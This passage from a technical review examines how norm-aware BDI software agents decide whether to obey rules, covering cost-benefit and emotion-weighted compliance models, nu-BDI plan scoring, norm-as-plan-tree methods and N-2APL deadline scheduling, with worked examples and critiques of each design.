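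Each average is the weighted score divided by the total probability. The average for obeying is 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.33, and the average for disobeying is 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.20. The agent's willingness to comply is the difference, 0.13.

If the result exceeds a threshold, here 0.05, the agent forms a desire to comply. The strength of that desire is the relevance multiplied by the willingness, which comes to 0.04. In the example, this is enough that the agent drops its intention to continue and leaves the building.

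With averaging, an additional benefit of compliance can make the agent less willing to comply. Suppose leaving would also certainly save the firefighter's equipment, which the agent values at 0.2. The average for obeying would fall from 0.33 to 0.28.

The researchers tested the design on square grids with sides of 3 to 10 cells. One more cell catches fire at each step, and the firefighter dies if fire cuts off every path to the door. They compared n-BDI with an agent that ignores the norm and an agent that leaves whenever more than 31% of the neighbouring cells are burning. They chose the 31% limit and n-BDI's threshold of 0.08 because these values performed best in trial runs. They ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of grid size, door size and number of victims.

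| Firefighter | Victims saved (%) | Firefighter survives (%) | Overall success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the norm | 99.96 | 22.49 | 22.48 |
| Fixed risk limit | 80.95 | 79.16 | 63.14 |
| n-BDI, values all lives equally | 87.83 | 76.80 | 66.76 |
| n-BDI, values its own life more | 84.22 | 79.80 | 66.17 |
| n-BDI, values victims' lives more | 99.87 | 36.46 | 36.41 |

Overall success is based on the product of the two survival rates. The percentage of victims saved is measured against the average number that the norm-ignoring firefighter could save, so that agent scores almost 100.

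The best n-BDI agent beat the fixed-limit agent by 3.6 percentage points, a relative improvement of 5.73%. Criado and colleagues attribute the gain to more flexible reasoning about the norm and expect a larger one with several firefighters. But the comparison does not isolate that cause, because the n-BDI agent also used its distance from the door and from nearby victims, while the fixed-limit agent decided when to leave only by counting burning cells. A fixed rule that included those distances might have closed some of the gap. The choice of values mattered far more than the choice between n-BDI and a fixed limit, since the n-BDI agent that put victims first had little more than half the overall success of the other two n-BDI agents.

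### Weighing costs and benefits

Another group of methods treats compliance as an ordinary decision about expected gains and losses. The most systematic version uses a Markov decision process, a standard model of choice under uncertainty. The designer lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and the reward, positive or negative, for reaching it. A program can then calculate a policy, which gives the best action in every state, taking later rewards into account. A normative Markov decision process adds the norms and their sanctions, so a violation may lead to a state in which the agent pays a fine.

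The ticket rule shows the calculation in its simplest form. Suppose a ticket costs €3 and the fine is €60. If inspectors catch 4% of passengers without tickets, travelling without a ticket costs €2.40 on average, so the agent does not buy one. If they catch 6%, the average cost is €3.60, so it buys one. With a full decision process, the agent can also account for later effects, such as a ban after a third offence.

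Fagundes, Billhardt and Ossowski proposed a model for self-interested agents in 2010. According to Criado and colleagues' review, these agents obtain norms from a repository and compare the expected utility of the states that would follow from obeying and from violating them. Boella and Lesmo had earlier treated the enforcer as an agent too, with its own motives and a limited ability to detect violations. An agent might therefore break a norm because it expects to escape detection or expects the enforcer not to act. Criado and colleagues note that Boella and Lesmo did not explain how to model the enforcer's behaviour or include it in the calculation.

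Unlike BOID, these methods take account of how much is at stake. An agent using them can break a minor rule to prevent a serious loss, even if the designer did not foresee the conflict. However, the methods need numbers that may be hard to obtain, especially the probability that a violation will be detected. The designer must also express every consequence on a single scale. When the probabilities are unknown, an agent may be able to learn from reward instead. Once an agent decides to comply, how it does so depends on the plans available.

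### Law as a price

The passenger agent that buys a ticket only when the expected fine exceeds the fare treats the fine as the price of breaking the law. It stops complying if inspections stop, and it has no reason to follow a norm that carries no sanction, however important the norm is.

López y López and colleagues gave agents a choice of strategies for responding to norms. A fearful agent obeys every norm that carries a sanction, a greedy one obeys norms that bring a reward, and a rebellious one obeys none. Criado and colleagues point out that an agent in this framework has no motive to comply when it has no information about enforcement.

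Their own simulations show the same pattern. They modelled a driving assistant that plans its user's routes and speeds under a rule that drivers must slow down in heavy rain or pay a fine. A version that considered only sanctions slowed down in most cases but ignored the rule where fines were low. In separate random simulations, varying how much importance society attached to the norms had no effect on agents that considered only sanctions or only their own goals.

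There is a case for having an agent treat the law as a price, breaking a rule only when it gains more than the expected fine. Such an agent has some of the flexibility that norm-aware agents are meant to have, and if the expected fine matched the harm done, its violations would be beneficial overall. But the fine would have to reflect both the harm and the chance of detection, and deciding how large it must be is difficult. For some norms, such as a ban on endangering other drivers, the designer may not want compliance to depend on how likely the agent thinks it is to be caught.

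Dignum and colleagues acknowledged in 2000 that, from a utilitarian point of view, an agent should obey when the chance of being caught multiplied by the punishment exceeds what the agent loses by obeying. They argued that people usually have another reason to obey, because a decent society also has a norm that people should meet their obligations. An agent that accepts this norm has a reason to buy a train ticket even when there are no inspectors. If enforcement is strong and the fine is high enough, an agent that rejects the norm may buy one too, so an observer could not tell the two apart.

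The n-BDI firefighter is only a partial answer. It sometimes obeys the order to leave even though it faces no sanction, so a cost-benefit agent does not need a fine to comply. But its willingness depends entirely on the chances of saving lives, and the importance of the norm affects only how strong the resulting desire is. If staying seemed to offer a better chance of saving lives, the agent would stay, even if all three experts gave the norm the highest rating.

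### Internalised norms

A person who has internalised a norm follows it without needing the threat of punishment. Criado and colleagues based their human-inspired model on the work of Jon Elster, a social theorist who explained compliance by self-interest, by expected sanctions and rewards, and by emotions such as shame. The model gives each of these factors a score from −1 to 1, where a positive score favours compliance. The agent's willingness to comply is the weighted average:

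willingness = (w₁ × self-interest + w₂ × sanctions and rewards + w₃ × emotions) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)

If willingness is above a threshold, the agent forms a desire to comply. If it is below the negative of that threshold, the agent forms a desire to break the norm. In between, the agent acts as it would have without the norm.

In the worked example, the user of the driving assistant has a fast new car and wants to show it off in a crowded area where heavy rain is likely. The scores are:

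- **Self-interest:** −0.9, because the user strongly wants to drive fast there.
- **Sanctions and rewards:** 0.25, because fines in the area are low.
- **Emotions:** 1, which combines shame at breaking a rule of the highest importance with fear of causing an accident.

With equal weights, willingness is (−0.9 + 0.25 + 1) / 3 = 0.12. This is just above the threshold of 0.1, so the assistant decides to comply. Without the emotions, willingness is (−0.9 + 0.25) / 2 = −0.33, and the assistant decides to break the rule.

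The decision to comply is fragile. The new desire to slow down has a strength of 0.29, compared with 0.9 for the desire to drive fast, and the model relies on a separate process to reconcile contradictory desires. If the user's desire to speed were 1 rather than 0.9, willingness would fall to 0.08 and the assistant would ignore the rule. The model therefore treats shame as one more drawback to weigh, and a strong enough desire can outweigh it.

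The calculation of fear also has a flaw. The assistant believes that driving fast has a 25% chance of causing an accident. The model multiplies the undesirability of the accident by this probability and divides the result by the total probability of all predicted consequences. Because the accident is the only predicted consequence, the 25% cancels out, and a 1% chance would produce the same fear.

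Criado and colleagues compared seven types of assistant, one for each combination of the three factors, over 1,000 simulated runs. The purely self-interested type never decided to slow down, the purely emotional type almost always did, and the type that combined emotions with sanctions was the most law-abiding. The researchers had expected the three basic types to behave this way, and the results follow closely from how they defined the types. The simulations show that a designer can predict an agent's conduct from its weights, but not that the agent would decide as its user would. The researchers left tests with people to future work.

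Emotions also brought back the field's original problem, because an agent that feels enough shame to ignore the consequences of a violation may obey norms as blindly as one with a filter. In the random simulations, purely emotional agents followed almost all norms when society considered those norms important. They did the same when they knew little about the consequences of their actions, since shame can only favour compliance. Criado and colleagues advise against using this type of agent alone in either situation.

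Shame is an early stage of internalisation in the theory of the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. On their scale, people first comply because of rewards and punishments, and then to avoid shame or feel pride. Later they accept the rule's purpose, and finally the rule becomes part of their identity. In BOID, obligations remain separate from desires, so the agent never reaches the last stage. A designer could copy a norm into the agent's permanent goals, but the agent might then keep following it after it is repealed. The human-inspired model avoids this by linking the strength of each new desire to the current relevance of the norm it is based on. When the norm expires, both fall to zero.

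### One norm from several perspectives

These methods mostly treat a norm as a demand that the agent either meets or does not. In the Umeå University doctoral thesis *Modeling Norms for Social Simulations*, Kammler (2025) argues that people respond in more varied ways. They pay attention to the parts of a norm that affect them, and they may look for a way around it. A norm can therefore motivate new behaviour as well as restrict existing behaviour. In an early example from Dignum and colleagues' paper, the agent leaves the country to avoid an obligation.

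Kammler's agents have needs and values, and they reason about a norm's consequences as they perceive them. One agent may obey a norm that another circumvents and a third breaks. An agent follows a habit when its usual action is still possible, looks for an alternative when it is not, and reasons most deeply when the norms have changed. Kammler demonstrates the design by simulating restaurant owners and their guests in three scenarios, one where the norm is inactive, one where agents can only obey it, and one where they can respond in different ways.

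The intended users are policymakers who want to test a rule on an artificial population before introducing it. An agent that finds a loophole is useful to them because it may reveal a weakness in the policy. A company that deploys an agent to act on its behalf might see the same ability as a fault.

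## Choosing and changing plans under norms

Once an agent has decided to obey a norm, it still needs a plan that complies. BDI agents take their plans from a library, which a programmer may have written before anyone thought of the norm. The commuter agent, for example, has a plan for taking the train but none for taking the train with a ticket. In several designs, the agent also decides at this stage whether to comply, by comparing plans that obey the norm with plans that break it.

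### Labelling plans and removing them

*NoA* (Kollingbaum and Norman, 2003) describes an agent architecture in which obligations motivate the agent to act, prohibitions restrict it and permissions allow it to pursue certain activities. The paper applies the architecture to automated business deals, where trust depends on agents carrying out contracts correctly.

When a NoA agent has an obligation, it checks each plan for fulfilling that obligation against its other norms. Suppose a contract obliges the agent to deliver a parcel, and it has plans for sending the parcel by road, rail or air. If no norm forbids these plans, the agent can use any of them. If the contract forbids air freight, the agent can still comply by choosing road or rail. If other norms forbid all three, the agent can deliver the parcel only by violating a norm. NoA labels each plan as consistent or inconsistent with the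 norms and keeps the inconsistent ones, so the agent can identify before it acts which plans would violate a norm.

These labels do not show how serious a violation would be. Meneguzzi and colleagues also note that Kollingbaum's 2005 thesis explains NoA with diagrams, English text and Java code, illustrates it with simple plans for a toy world of blocks, and reports no tests.

*Norm-Based Behaviour Modification in BDI Agents* (Felipe Meneguzzi and Michael Luck, 2009) describes an agent that changes its own plan library in response to norms. The agent receives norms the same way it receives other information about its surroundings, so the rules can change while it runs. It may accept or ignore a new norm. When an accepted obligation comes into force, the agent gains a goal and a plan for fulfilling it. When a prohibition comes into force, the agent finds the plans in its library that would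 violate it and suppresses them until the prohibition expires.

This method is coarse, because a norm can refer only to one exact version of a plan or to every version of it. Suppose an agent has a plan for evacuating people from one area to another, and area 2 becomes unsafe. The designer must either write a separate norm for each starting point, forbidding evacuation from there to area 2, or forbid evacuation altogether. Winikoff and colleagues add that the agent cannot intentionally break a norm. It can ignore a norm when the norm arrives, but it may not yet know what it would have to give up to comply.

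### Restricting a plan's variables

ν-BDI makes finer distinctions by using the fact that a BDI plan is usually a template. Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Nu-BDI*, give the example of a flood plan with three steps: isolate area X, evacuate its people to area Y, and reroute its traffic through area Z. A prohibition on evacuating people to unsafe areas does not have to disable this plan. It only has to exclude some values of Y.

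Suppose area 2 is flooding and areas 3 and 6 are unsafe. A second norm obliges agents to reroute traffic through a nearby area, which means one with a number between one and three higher than the flooded area's. The program goes through the plan and attaches limits to its steps:

- **Isolate area 2:** no limits.
- **Evacuate area 2 to area Y:** Y must not be 3 or 6.
- **Reroute traffic through area Z:** Z must be between 3 and 5.

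The program copies the limits of an obligation unchanged and reverses those of a prohibition. It then collects all the limits in one place, so the agent can check the whole plan as soon as it has filled in the variables. If the agent checked each step only when it reached that step, it might isolate the area and then find that it had no permitted place to send the people.

The number of checks grows with the product of the number of plans, the number of steps in the longest plan and the number of active norms. An agent with 50 plans of up to eight steps and 20 active norms would need at most 8,000 checks.

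Read literally, the published rule for reversing a prohibition reverses each limit separately and requires all the results to hold. Under a ban on areas 10 to 20, the area number would then have to be both below 10 and above 20, so the agent would reject every version of the plan. To avoid this, a programmer has to join the two reversed limits with "or".

Once the limits are in place, Meneguzzi and colleagues have the agent rank its plans. They rejected the simplest method, taking the first plan that satisfies the limits, because the agent would overlook plans that fulfil more of its obligations and could do nothing when every available plan broke a norm.

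### How ν-BDI ranks its options

In the fuller version of ν-BDI, which Meneguzzi and colleagues published in 2015, the agent simulates each option before choosing one. The procedure has four steps:

1. The agent updates its beliefs, activates any norms whose conditions have become true and removes any that have expired.
2. It takes the next event from its queue, finds the plans that respond to it, and lists every way of filling in their variables that its beliefs allow.
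3. It simulates each option on a copy of its beliefs, updating the norms after every action, and counts the norms that the option fulfils and violates.
4. It gives each option a score and adopts the one with the highest.

The score is:

score = base value + (fulfilments × fulfilment weight) − (violations × violation weight)

The base value is what the agent gains from achieving the plan's goal. The designer sets the two weights.

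In the worked example, area 1 is at high risk from a flood and areas 2 to 5 are not. The plan is to isolate area 1, evacuate its people to a second area and bring in emergency services from a third, which must be higher-numbered than the second. Isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe, which activates a prohibition on evacuating people there. Evacuating area 1 activates an obligation to send the emergency services from area 2, 3 or 4. The base value is 0 and both weights are 1.

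| People go to | Services come from | Prohibition | Obligation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 2 | Area 3 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 4 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 5 | Violated | Violated | −2 |
| Area 3 | Area 4 | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | 2 |
| Area 3 | Area 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |
| Area 4 | Area 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |

The agent therefore sends the people to area 3 and brings the services from area 4. When it makes this choice, area 2 is still safe and neither norm is in force. An agent that checked only the norms in force at that moment would find nothing wrong with any of the six options. The simulation shows that the plan itself will trigger both norms.

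Meneguzzi and colleagues describe the method as "selective and incremental" violation for cases where the agent could not otherwise achieve its goal. But the procedure picks the highest-scoring plan, even if it violates a norm and a compliant plan is available. Suppose area 2 is much closer than the others, so sending people there has a base value of 3. Evacuating to area 2 with services from area 3 would then score 3 and beat the fully compliant option, which scores 2.

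A designer who wants violations only as a last resort can make the violation weight larger than any possible difference in the rest of the score. The agent will then choose an option with the fewest violations. To rule out foreseeable violations, the designer can set the base value and the fulfilment weight to zero and discard every option with a negative score. The agent then cannot override a norm even when that is the only way to achieve its goal.

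The formula also gives every violation the same weight, so sending people into danger counts the same as calling emergency services from too far away. In addition, it rewards an agent whenever a prohibition expires unbroken, because it treats the prohibition as fulfilled. In the example, the emergency services make area 2 safe again, which ends the prohibition and earns a point for the options that avoided area 2. A plan that never endangered area 2 would not earn that point. Weighting each norm separately and dropping the fulfilment bonus for prohibitions would remove both problems.

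The simulation stops at the end of the plan, so if the plan leaves an obligation unfulfilled and the obligation expires later, the agent does not count a violation. The programmer must also describe the effects of every action, and the simulation assumes that actions always succeed.

Meneguzzi and colleagues report that they tested ν-BDI on a hypothetical evacuation and that the overhead of reasoning about norms stayed within reasonable bounds. They give no running times and leave a detailed analysis of the added complexity to future work.

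### Building a plan and scoring it

ν-BDI can only choose among versions of plans that a programmer has already written. Shams and colleagues have their agent build plans from individual actions, each with conditions that must hold, effects and a duration. Actions may overlap in time. The agent can also have several goals that conflict, and a sequence of actions counts as a plan if it achieves at least one of them.

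The agent scores a plan by adding the values of the goals it achieves and subtracting the penalties for the norms it violates:

utility = total value of goals achieved − total penalties for violations

In their earthquake scenario, running a hospital is worth 25 and organising a survivors' camp is worth 18. Suppose one plan achieves both goals but builds the shelter too soon after a shock, which carries the penalty of 5. It scores 25 + 18 − 5 = 38. Another plan breaks no norms but achieves only the hospital, so it scores 25. The agent chooses the first plan. It would prefer to comply only if the penalty were more than 18, the value of the camp it would give up by complying.

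Because each norm has its own penalty, the agent can treat some violations as worse than others. It gets no reward for complying with a norm, and no penalty for missing a goal beyond losing that goal's value. *Argumentation based Reasoning about Plans Maintenance Goals and Norms* describes a broader comparison, in which the agent weighs the goals it achieves and the norms it follows against the goals it misses and the norms it breaks.

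The definitions of a goal and a plan also affect the result. A plan achieves a goal if the goal's requirements all hold at one moment. The hospital needs medics, water and medicines, so a plan that provides all three at once earns the full 25 points, even if the water stops immediately afterwards. Since every plan must achieve a goal, the agent cannot choose to do nothing. If the only available plan achieved a goal worth 3 and incurred a penalty of 10, the method would return it as the best plan, with a score of −7.

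Shams and colleagues implemented the method in answer set programming, in which a programmer describes the conditions a solution must meet and a general-purpose solver finds the solutions. They proved that the solver's answers match the valid plans exactly, and present the program as a proof of concept.

An agent that builds its own plans can find combinations of actions that no programmer thought of, but it must search far more possibilities. Meneguzzi and colleagues point out that this kind of planning is NP-complete in some settings. ν-BDI avoids the problem by looking ahead only to the end of a plan in its library.

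### Turning a norm into a small tree of plans

To work with an existing BDI platform, ν-BDI and the planner each need either changes to the platform or a separate solver. Winikoff and colleagues developed their method in 2026 to avoid this. A BDI program is already a tree, in which each goal branches into alternative plans and each plan into steps. They turn every norm into a small tree of the same kind, so the platform can run it like any other part of the program.

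The tree for the ticket norm starts with the goal of dealing with the norm, which has three plans:

- **Violate:** a paying passenger does nothing and accepts the likely fine and loss of reputation.
- **Conform:** a paying passenger buys a ticket.
- **Not applicable:** anyone else does nothing, with no consequences.

For a prohibition, the action appears in different branches. If the norm forbids phone calls on the train, the agent makes the call in the violating branch and does nothing in the conforming branch. The agent also makes the call in the "not applicable" branch, because there the norm does not cover that agent.

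The programmer then links the norm's tree to the agent's existing plans. For an obligation, the link must go where the agent can still do what the norm requires. It can go at the start of the public transport plan if the railway sells tickets online, but it must come after the agent goes to the station if the railway sells them only there. For a prohibition, the programmer replaces each occurrence of the forbidden action with a link to the norm's tree. If phone calls are forbidden, for example, the agent must choose whether to break the rule before making one.

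Next, the programmer labels the options with their relevant properties, which Winikoff and colleagues call valuings. For example, driving is fast and has a medium cost. The programmer also states which properties the agent prefers. These preferences must not be circular, but they do not have to be numerical or rank every pair of options. When the agent has a goal to pursue, it picks a plan with no available alternative that it prefers.

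Any plan that links to the norm's branches also inherits their properties. The agent therefore includes the cost of a ticket or a fine when it compares public transport with driving. Without this step, the train would look free until the agent had chosen it.

### When the agent buys a ticket, rides without one or drives

In the worked example, walking costs nothing, a ticket costs 1, driving costs 2 and a ride-share costs 3. The fine has an anticipated cost of 1.5, which allows for the chance that the agent will not have to pay it. These costs are only relative.

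The agent compares speed first and uses cost to settle ties. Driving and ride-sharing are fast, public transport is medium and walking is slow. If the agent values sustainability, it rates public transport and walking one step faster than they are. Public transport then ties with driving, so the agent compares them on cost.

The agent may also treat a ticket as a contribution to the public good. It multiplies the ticket price by a factor, av, which is below 1 if it values such spending and 1 or more if it does not. Winikoff and colleagues ran the program for an agent that lives too far from work to walk:

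| Situation | Factor av | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Does not value sustainability, has a car | Irrelevant | Drives |
| Does not value sustainability, has no car | Irrelevant | Takes a ride-share |
| Values sustainability, needs no ticket | Irrelevant | Takes public transport |
| Values sustainability, must have a ticket | 0.5 | Buys a ticket and takes public transport |
| Values sustainability, must have a ticket | 2 | Takes public transport without a ticket |
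| Values sustainability, has a car that is cheaper to run | 1 | Drives |

When av is 0.5, the ticket's adjusted cost is 0.5. This is less than the anticipated fine of 1.5, so the agent buys the ticket. When av is 2, the adjusted cost is 2, so the agent risks the fine. The choice changes when av is 1.5. An agent with an av of 1.2 places no special value on public spending, but it still buys a ticket because the adjusted cost is less than the anticipated fine.

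At the original prices, an agent that values sustainability never drives, because driving costs 2 and it can always use public transport for 1.5 or less, either by buying a ticket or by risking the fine. To show the norm changing the agent's plan, Winikoff and colleagues reduced the cost of driving. With av at 1, driving has to cost less than 1 to be cheaper than both buying a ticket and risking the fine. Without the norm, the agent would still have taken the train, because it would not have known about the cost of the ticket or the fine.

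By the same arithmetic, stricter enforcement could backfire. For an agent with a car and a factor of 2.5, the ticket's adjusted cost is 2.5. At the original fine, this agent rides the train without a ticket. If more inspections raised the anticipated fine to 3, taking the train with or without a ticket would cost more than driving, so the agent would drive and the railway would still not sell it a ticket.

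The example's preference rules compare only speed and cost, so the loss of reputation in the violating branch has no effect on the choice. Speed also has absolute priority over cost, so an agent that does not value sustainability and has no car would take a ride-share at 300 as readily as at 3. BOID's fixed orders have the same weakness, but here a programmer could replace the preferences with a weighted sum.

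### Changing the rules without rewriting the plans

Because the norm has its own tree, a programmer can often change a rule without touching the agent's other plans. For example, the programmer can exempt children under five, or people of 65 and over outside peak hours, by changing only the definition of a paying passenger.

Adding a new type of ticket takes more work. Suppose some passengers can buy a cheaper concession ticket but must carry a card proving they are entitled to it. The tree for this norm has four branches, because a passenger can violate it by having no ticket or by having a concession ticket without the card. The programmer adds the new tree, adjusts the existing link and excludes these passengers from the original ticket norm. The plans for driving, walking and ride-sharing stay the same.

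The method can also handle a plan that fails. In another example, an agent is allowed to work from home no more than three days a week. Once it has used up those days, it sets out for the office to comply. If the journey fails and the agent is late for a meeting, it prefers being on time to keeping the norm, so it works from home.

Winikoff and colleagues implemented the commuting scenario in Jason, a widely used BDI language. Each link takes one line of code, and another line defines what makes a plan the best available. They also explain how to write the program without Jason's special features, and how the platforms SARL and JACK would make parts of it easier. Programmers currently write most of the code by hand, although a tool could use the trees to generate everything except the preferences. The researchers have not yet built a larger system or measured how much the extra reasoning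 slows an agent down.

### How the earlier systems compare

Winikoff and colleagues compared their method with earlier systems on the three abilities they require of a norm-aware agent, and on whether each works on an existing, unmodified BDI platform.

Besides the approaches above and the deadline-based languages N-2APL and N-Jason, their comparison includes three others. In *NBDI*, by Neto, da Silva and de Lucena, the agent works out how far fulfilling each norm, including any reward, would advance its desires, and how far violating it and suffering the punishment would. It complies if fulfilment scores at least as well. However, a punishment that imposes a duty can never count against violation. In their rescue scenario, a team that uses helicopters in bad weather must give back some of its troops, but the calculation treats this as neutral, or as a benefit if the team wanted to return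 them.

JaCaMo combines Jason with a model of an organisation. It notifies an agent of a new obligation but does not provide a way to reason about it. Other programs use social commitments, which are promises between agents. These usually carry no sanctions, so an agent has no consequences to weigh when deciding whether to break one.

| Approach | Adds steps to comply | Can violate knowingly | Selects plans using norms | Works on an unmodified BDI platform |
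|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meneguzzi and Luck (2009) | No | No | Only by suppressing plans | No |
| N-2APL | No | Yes | No | No |
| N-Jason | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| NBDI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| ν-BDI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| JaCaMo | No | Yes | No | No |
| Social commitments | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Winikoff and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some entries depend on how one reads the headings. Meneguzzi and Luck's agent adopts new goals and plans to fulfil obligations, but it presumably gets a "no" in the first column because those plans are separate, whereas buying a ticket has to happen at the right point in the journey. JaCaMo gets a "yes" for knowing violation even though the programmer has to supply the reasoning.

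The table also compares features rather than performance, and the researchers chose the features that their own method was designed to provide. ν-BDI would do better on other criteria, because it can apply one norm to a whole range of a plan's variables and detect norms that the plan itself will trigger.

### Prohibitions on situations

The tree method has no general way to handle a prohibition on a situation, such as being on a train without a ticket. When a norm forbids an action, the programmer can find that action in the agent's plans and replace it with a link. But a forbidden situation may not appear in the plans, because it results from the effects of actions, sometimes several combined. To avoid it, the agent would need to look ahead, which BDI platforms don't support.

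Winikoff and colleagues suggest, as a substitute, banning the action that leads to the situation, but this fails when there is no single action to forbid. Suppose a delivery robot must not run out of power in a corridor. Driving, waiting and carrying a load all use power, and each is harmless on most trips. Banning any of them would stop the robot from doing its job, so the robot needs to estimate how much power the whole trip will use.

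Sometimes, though, the rule-maker does intend to ban the action. In an example from Meneguzzi and colleagues, the law allows a person to be under the influence of opiates, since a doctor may have prescribed morphine, but forbids reaching that state by taking heroin. The researchers therefore let norms in ν-BDI refer to either actions or situations.

ν-BDI can check for a forbidden situation because its simulation predicts what the agent will believe after each action. With a description of how much power each action uses, it could reject a trip that would leave the robot stranded. The prediction would still be wrong if an action failed or used more power than expected.

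Winikoff and colleagues propose two ways to close the gap in their method. They could build on existing work that adds look-ahead planning to BDI agents, or summarise the effects of actions and pass those summaries up the tree for the agent to check. If programmers described the effects of every action, software could also find the places where a plan needs a link to a norm. Winikoff and colleagues are not sure this would save enough work to justify writing the descriptions.

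## Scheduling duties that have deadlines

ν-BDI and the tree method choose a plan for one goal at a time. Neither works out whether the agent has time for everything it has chosen. A reviewer who owes two reviews and then faces a family emergency may have a good plan for each task and still be unable to finish all three. Alechina and colleagues designed the programming language N-2APL for agents in this position. It extends an existing BDI language, 2APL, with deadlines, durations and a ranking of goals and sanctions.

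### Plans with durations, deadlines and priorities

In N-2APL, each goal can have a deadline and each plan has an estimated duration. When an organisation sends the agent an obligation, the agent adopts it as a goal with the same deadline. The goal's priority reflects how important it is to avoid the sanction. A prohibition gets its priority in the same way, but it has no deadline. The programmer sets these priorities, and so decides whether the agent is social or selfish.

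Some plans in N-2APL are atomic, meaning they need the agent's undivided attention. Two atomic plans cannot overlap, but an atomic plan can overlap with an ordinary one. For example, the agent can review only one paper at a time, but it can do so while eating a sandwich on a train.

Deadlines are hard, so a goal has no value once its deadline has passed. The agent drops any plan that would finish late, because it will incur the sanction anyway. This works for a review that is useless after the organisers have notified the authors, but not for a perdurant duty, which the agent still has to fulfil after violating it.

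### Feasible and preference-maximal sets

A set of plans is feasible if the agent can finish all of them on time without overlapping two atomic plans. For a plan π, let start(π) be the time at which it next runs, left(π) the running time it still needs, and due(π) its deadline. Feasibility then has three conditions:

- For every plan π in the set, start(π) + left(π) ≤ due(π).
- For any two atomic plans π and π′, either start(π) + left(π) ≤ start(π′) or start(π′) + left(π′) ≤ start(π).
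- If an atomic plan is already running, no other atomic plan starts until it has finished.

The agent can therefore abandon a running atomic plan, but it cannot pause one to run another.

Many sets may be feasible, including the empty one. Alechina and colleagues require the agent to commit to a preference-maximal set, which is a feasible set with a good reason for every omission. Let Π be all the candidate plans, Γ the chosen ones, Δ the prohibitions and pr the priority of a plan or prohibition. Γ is preference-maximal if it is feasible and at least one of these statements holds for every plan π that is in Π but not in Γ:

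- The agent could not finish π on time even if it did nothing else: {π} is not feasible.
- π clashes with chosen plans that matter at least as much: for some Γ′ ⊆ Γ, Γ′ ∪ {π} is not feasible, and pr(π′) ≥ pr(π) for every π′ in Γ′.
- π breaks a prohibition that matters at least as much: for some p in Δ, p is among the effects of π and pr(p) ≥ pr(π).

Read literally, this definition covers only why the agent may leave a plan out. It does not stop the agent from including a plan that breaks a more important prohibition, but the scheduling algorithm adds that check.

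### The scheduling algorithm

The agent builds its schedule by considering plans one at a time:

1. It sorts the candidate plans from highest to lowest priority.
2. It takes the next plan and finds any prohibitions that the plan would break. If one of them has a higher priority than the plan, the agent drops the plan.
3. If the plan is not atomic, the agent keeps it as long as it can finish on time when started now.
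4. If the plan is atomic, the agent inserts it among the atomic plans it has already kept, in order of deadline, and moves those with later deadlines back to make room.
5. If every atomic plan still meets its deadline, the agent keeps the new arrangement. Otherwise, it drops the new plan and restores the previous start times.
6. It returns to step 2 until it has considered every plan.

The algorithm is fast because it tests only one order. If some order of a set of atomic plans meets all the deadlines, then running the plans in order of deadline, earliest first, also meets them. With ten plans, this saves the agent from searching more than three million possible orders. The running time grows with the square of the number of plans.

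Suppose an agent has three atomic plans at hour 0:

| Plan | Duration | Deadline | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal with the emergency | 2 hours | Hour 2 | 10 |
| Write the major review | 3 hours | Hour 5 | 8 |
| Write the minor review | 2 hours | Hour 4 | 3 |

The agent first schedules the emergency for hours 0 to 2. It then adds the major review in hours 2 to 5, which just meets its deadline. The minor review has an earlier deadline than the major one, so the agent tries it in hours 2 to 4. This would move the major review to hours 4 to 7, two hours past its deadline. The agent therefore drops the minor review and accepts the sanction.

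An agent that used only deadlines would have written the minor review second and finished the major one late. The emergency and the minor review form a feasible set, but it is not preference-maximal, because the major review has a higher priority than the minor one and also fits alongside the emergency.

The published pseudocode has a mistake that a programmer would need to fix. If an atomic plan is already running, the algorithm sets that plan's start time to "now" without moving a more important plan that it has already scheduled for then. The deadline test counts the time for both plans, but the finished schedule has the agent run them simultaneously.

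### Why the agent does not look for the best schedule

Alechina and colleagues call an agent perfectly norm-aware rational if it always commits to an optimal set of plans. When priorities are numbers, an optimal set is a feasible one with the highest total priority. They proved that no such agent can deliberate tractably, because its task includes the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. In that problem, somebody packing a bag with a weight limit must choose the items with the greatest total value. If all the agent's plans have the same deadline, the time before it corresponds to the weight limit, each plan's duration to an item's weight, and its priority to the item's value.

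N-2APL avoids the problem by treating priorities as ordinal, so only their order matters. A plan with a higher priority outweighs any number of plans with lower priorities. Alechina and colleagues proved that their algorithm always returns a preference-maximal set under this assumption. When the algorithm rejects an atomic plan for lack of time, every plan it has already kept has an equal or higher priority, so the omission is justified.

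This assumption is a problem when several smaller goals together matter more than a large one. Suppose three atomic plans are all due at hour 4. One takes 4 hours and is worth 8, and the other two take 2 hours each and are worth 5 each. N-2APL adds the 4-hour plan to the schedule first, which leaves no time for the others. The resulting schedule is worth 8, while the two shorter plans together would have been worth 10.

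Ties cause a similar loss even when only the order matters. If all three plans had the same priority, the agent could still choose the 4-hour plan and achieve one goal instead of two. It could avoid this loss without much computation. *Lawler-Moore Speedups via Additive Combinatorics* (2026) notes that when all jobs count equally, the Moore–Hodgson algorithm solves the problem in about n log n steps for n jobs.

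### How hard the optimal schedule really is

The knapsack result rules out a method that is fast in every case, but many practical cases are easy. Scheduling researchers have studied the same problem since the 1960s as minimising the total weight of late jobs. *Compressing the Lawler-Moore Dynamic Program for Weighted Tardy Jobs* (Jansen, Schumacher and Wambsganz, 2026) describes the classic exact method, which Lawler and Moore published in 1969. The method takes the jobs in order of deadline and records the highest value achievable for each total amount of working time.

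With the three plans due at hour 4, the record develops as follows:

| Plans considered so far | Best value using 2 hours | Best value using 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| The 4-hour plan | None possible | 8 |
| The 4-hour plan and one 2-hour plan | 5 | 8 |
| All three plans | 5 | 10 |

In the last row, the method adds the remaining 2-hour plan to the best 2-hour result, which gives 5 + 5 = 10. This is more than 8, so the method chooses the two shorter plans.

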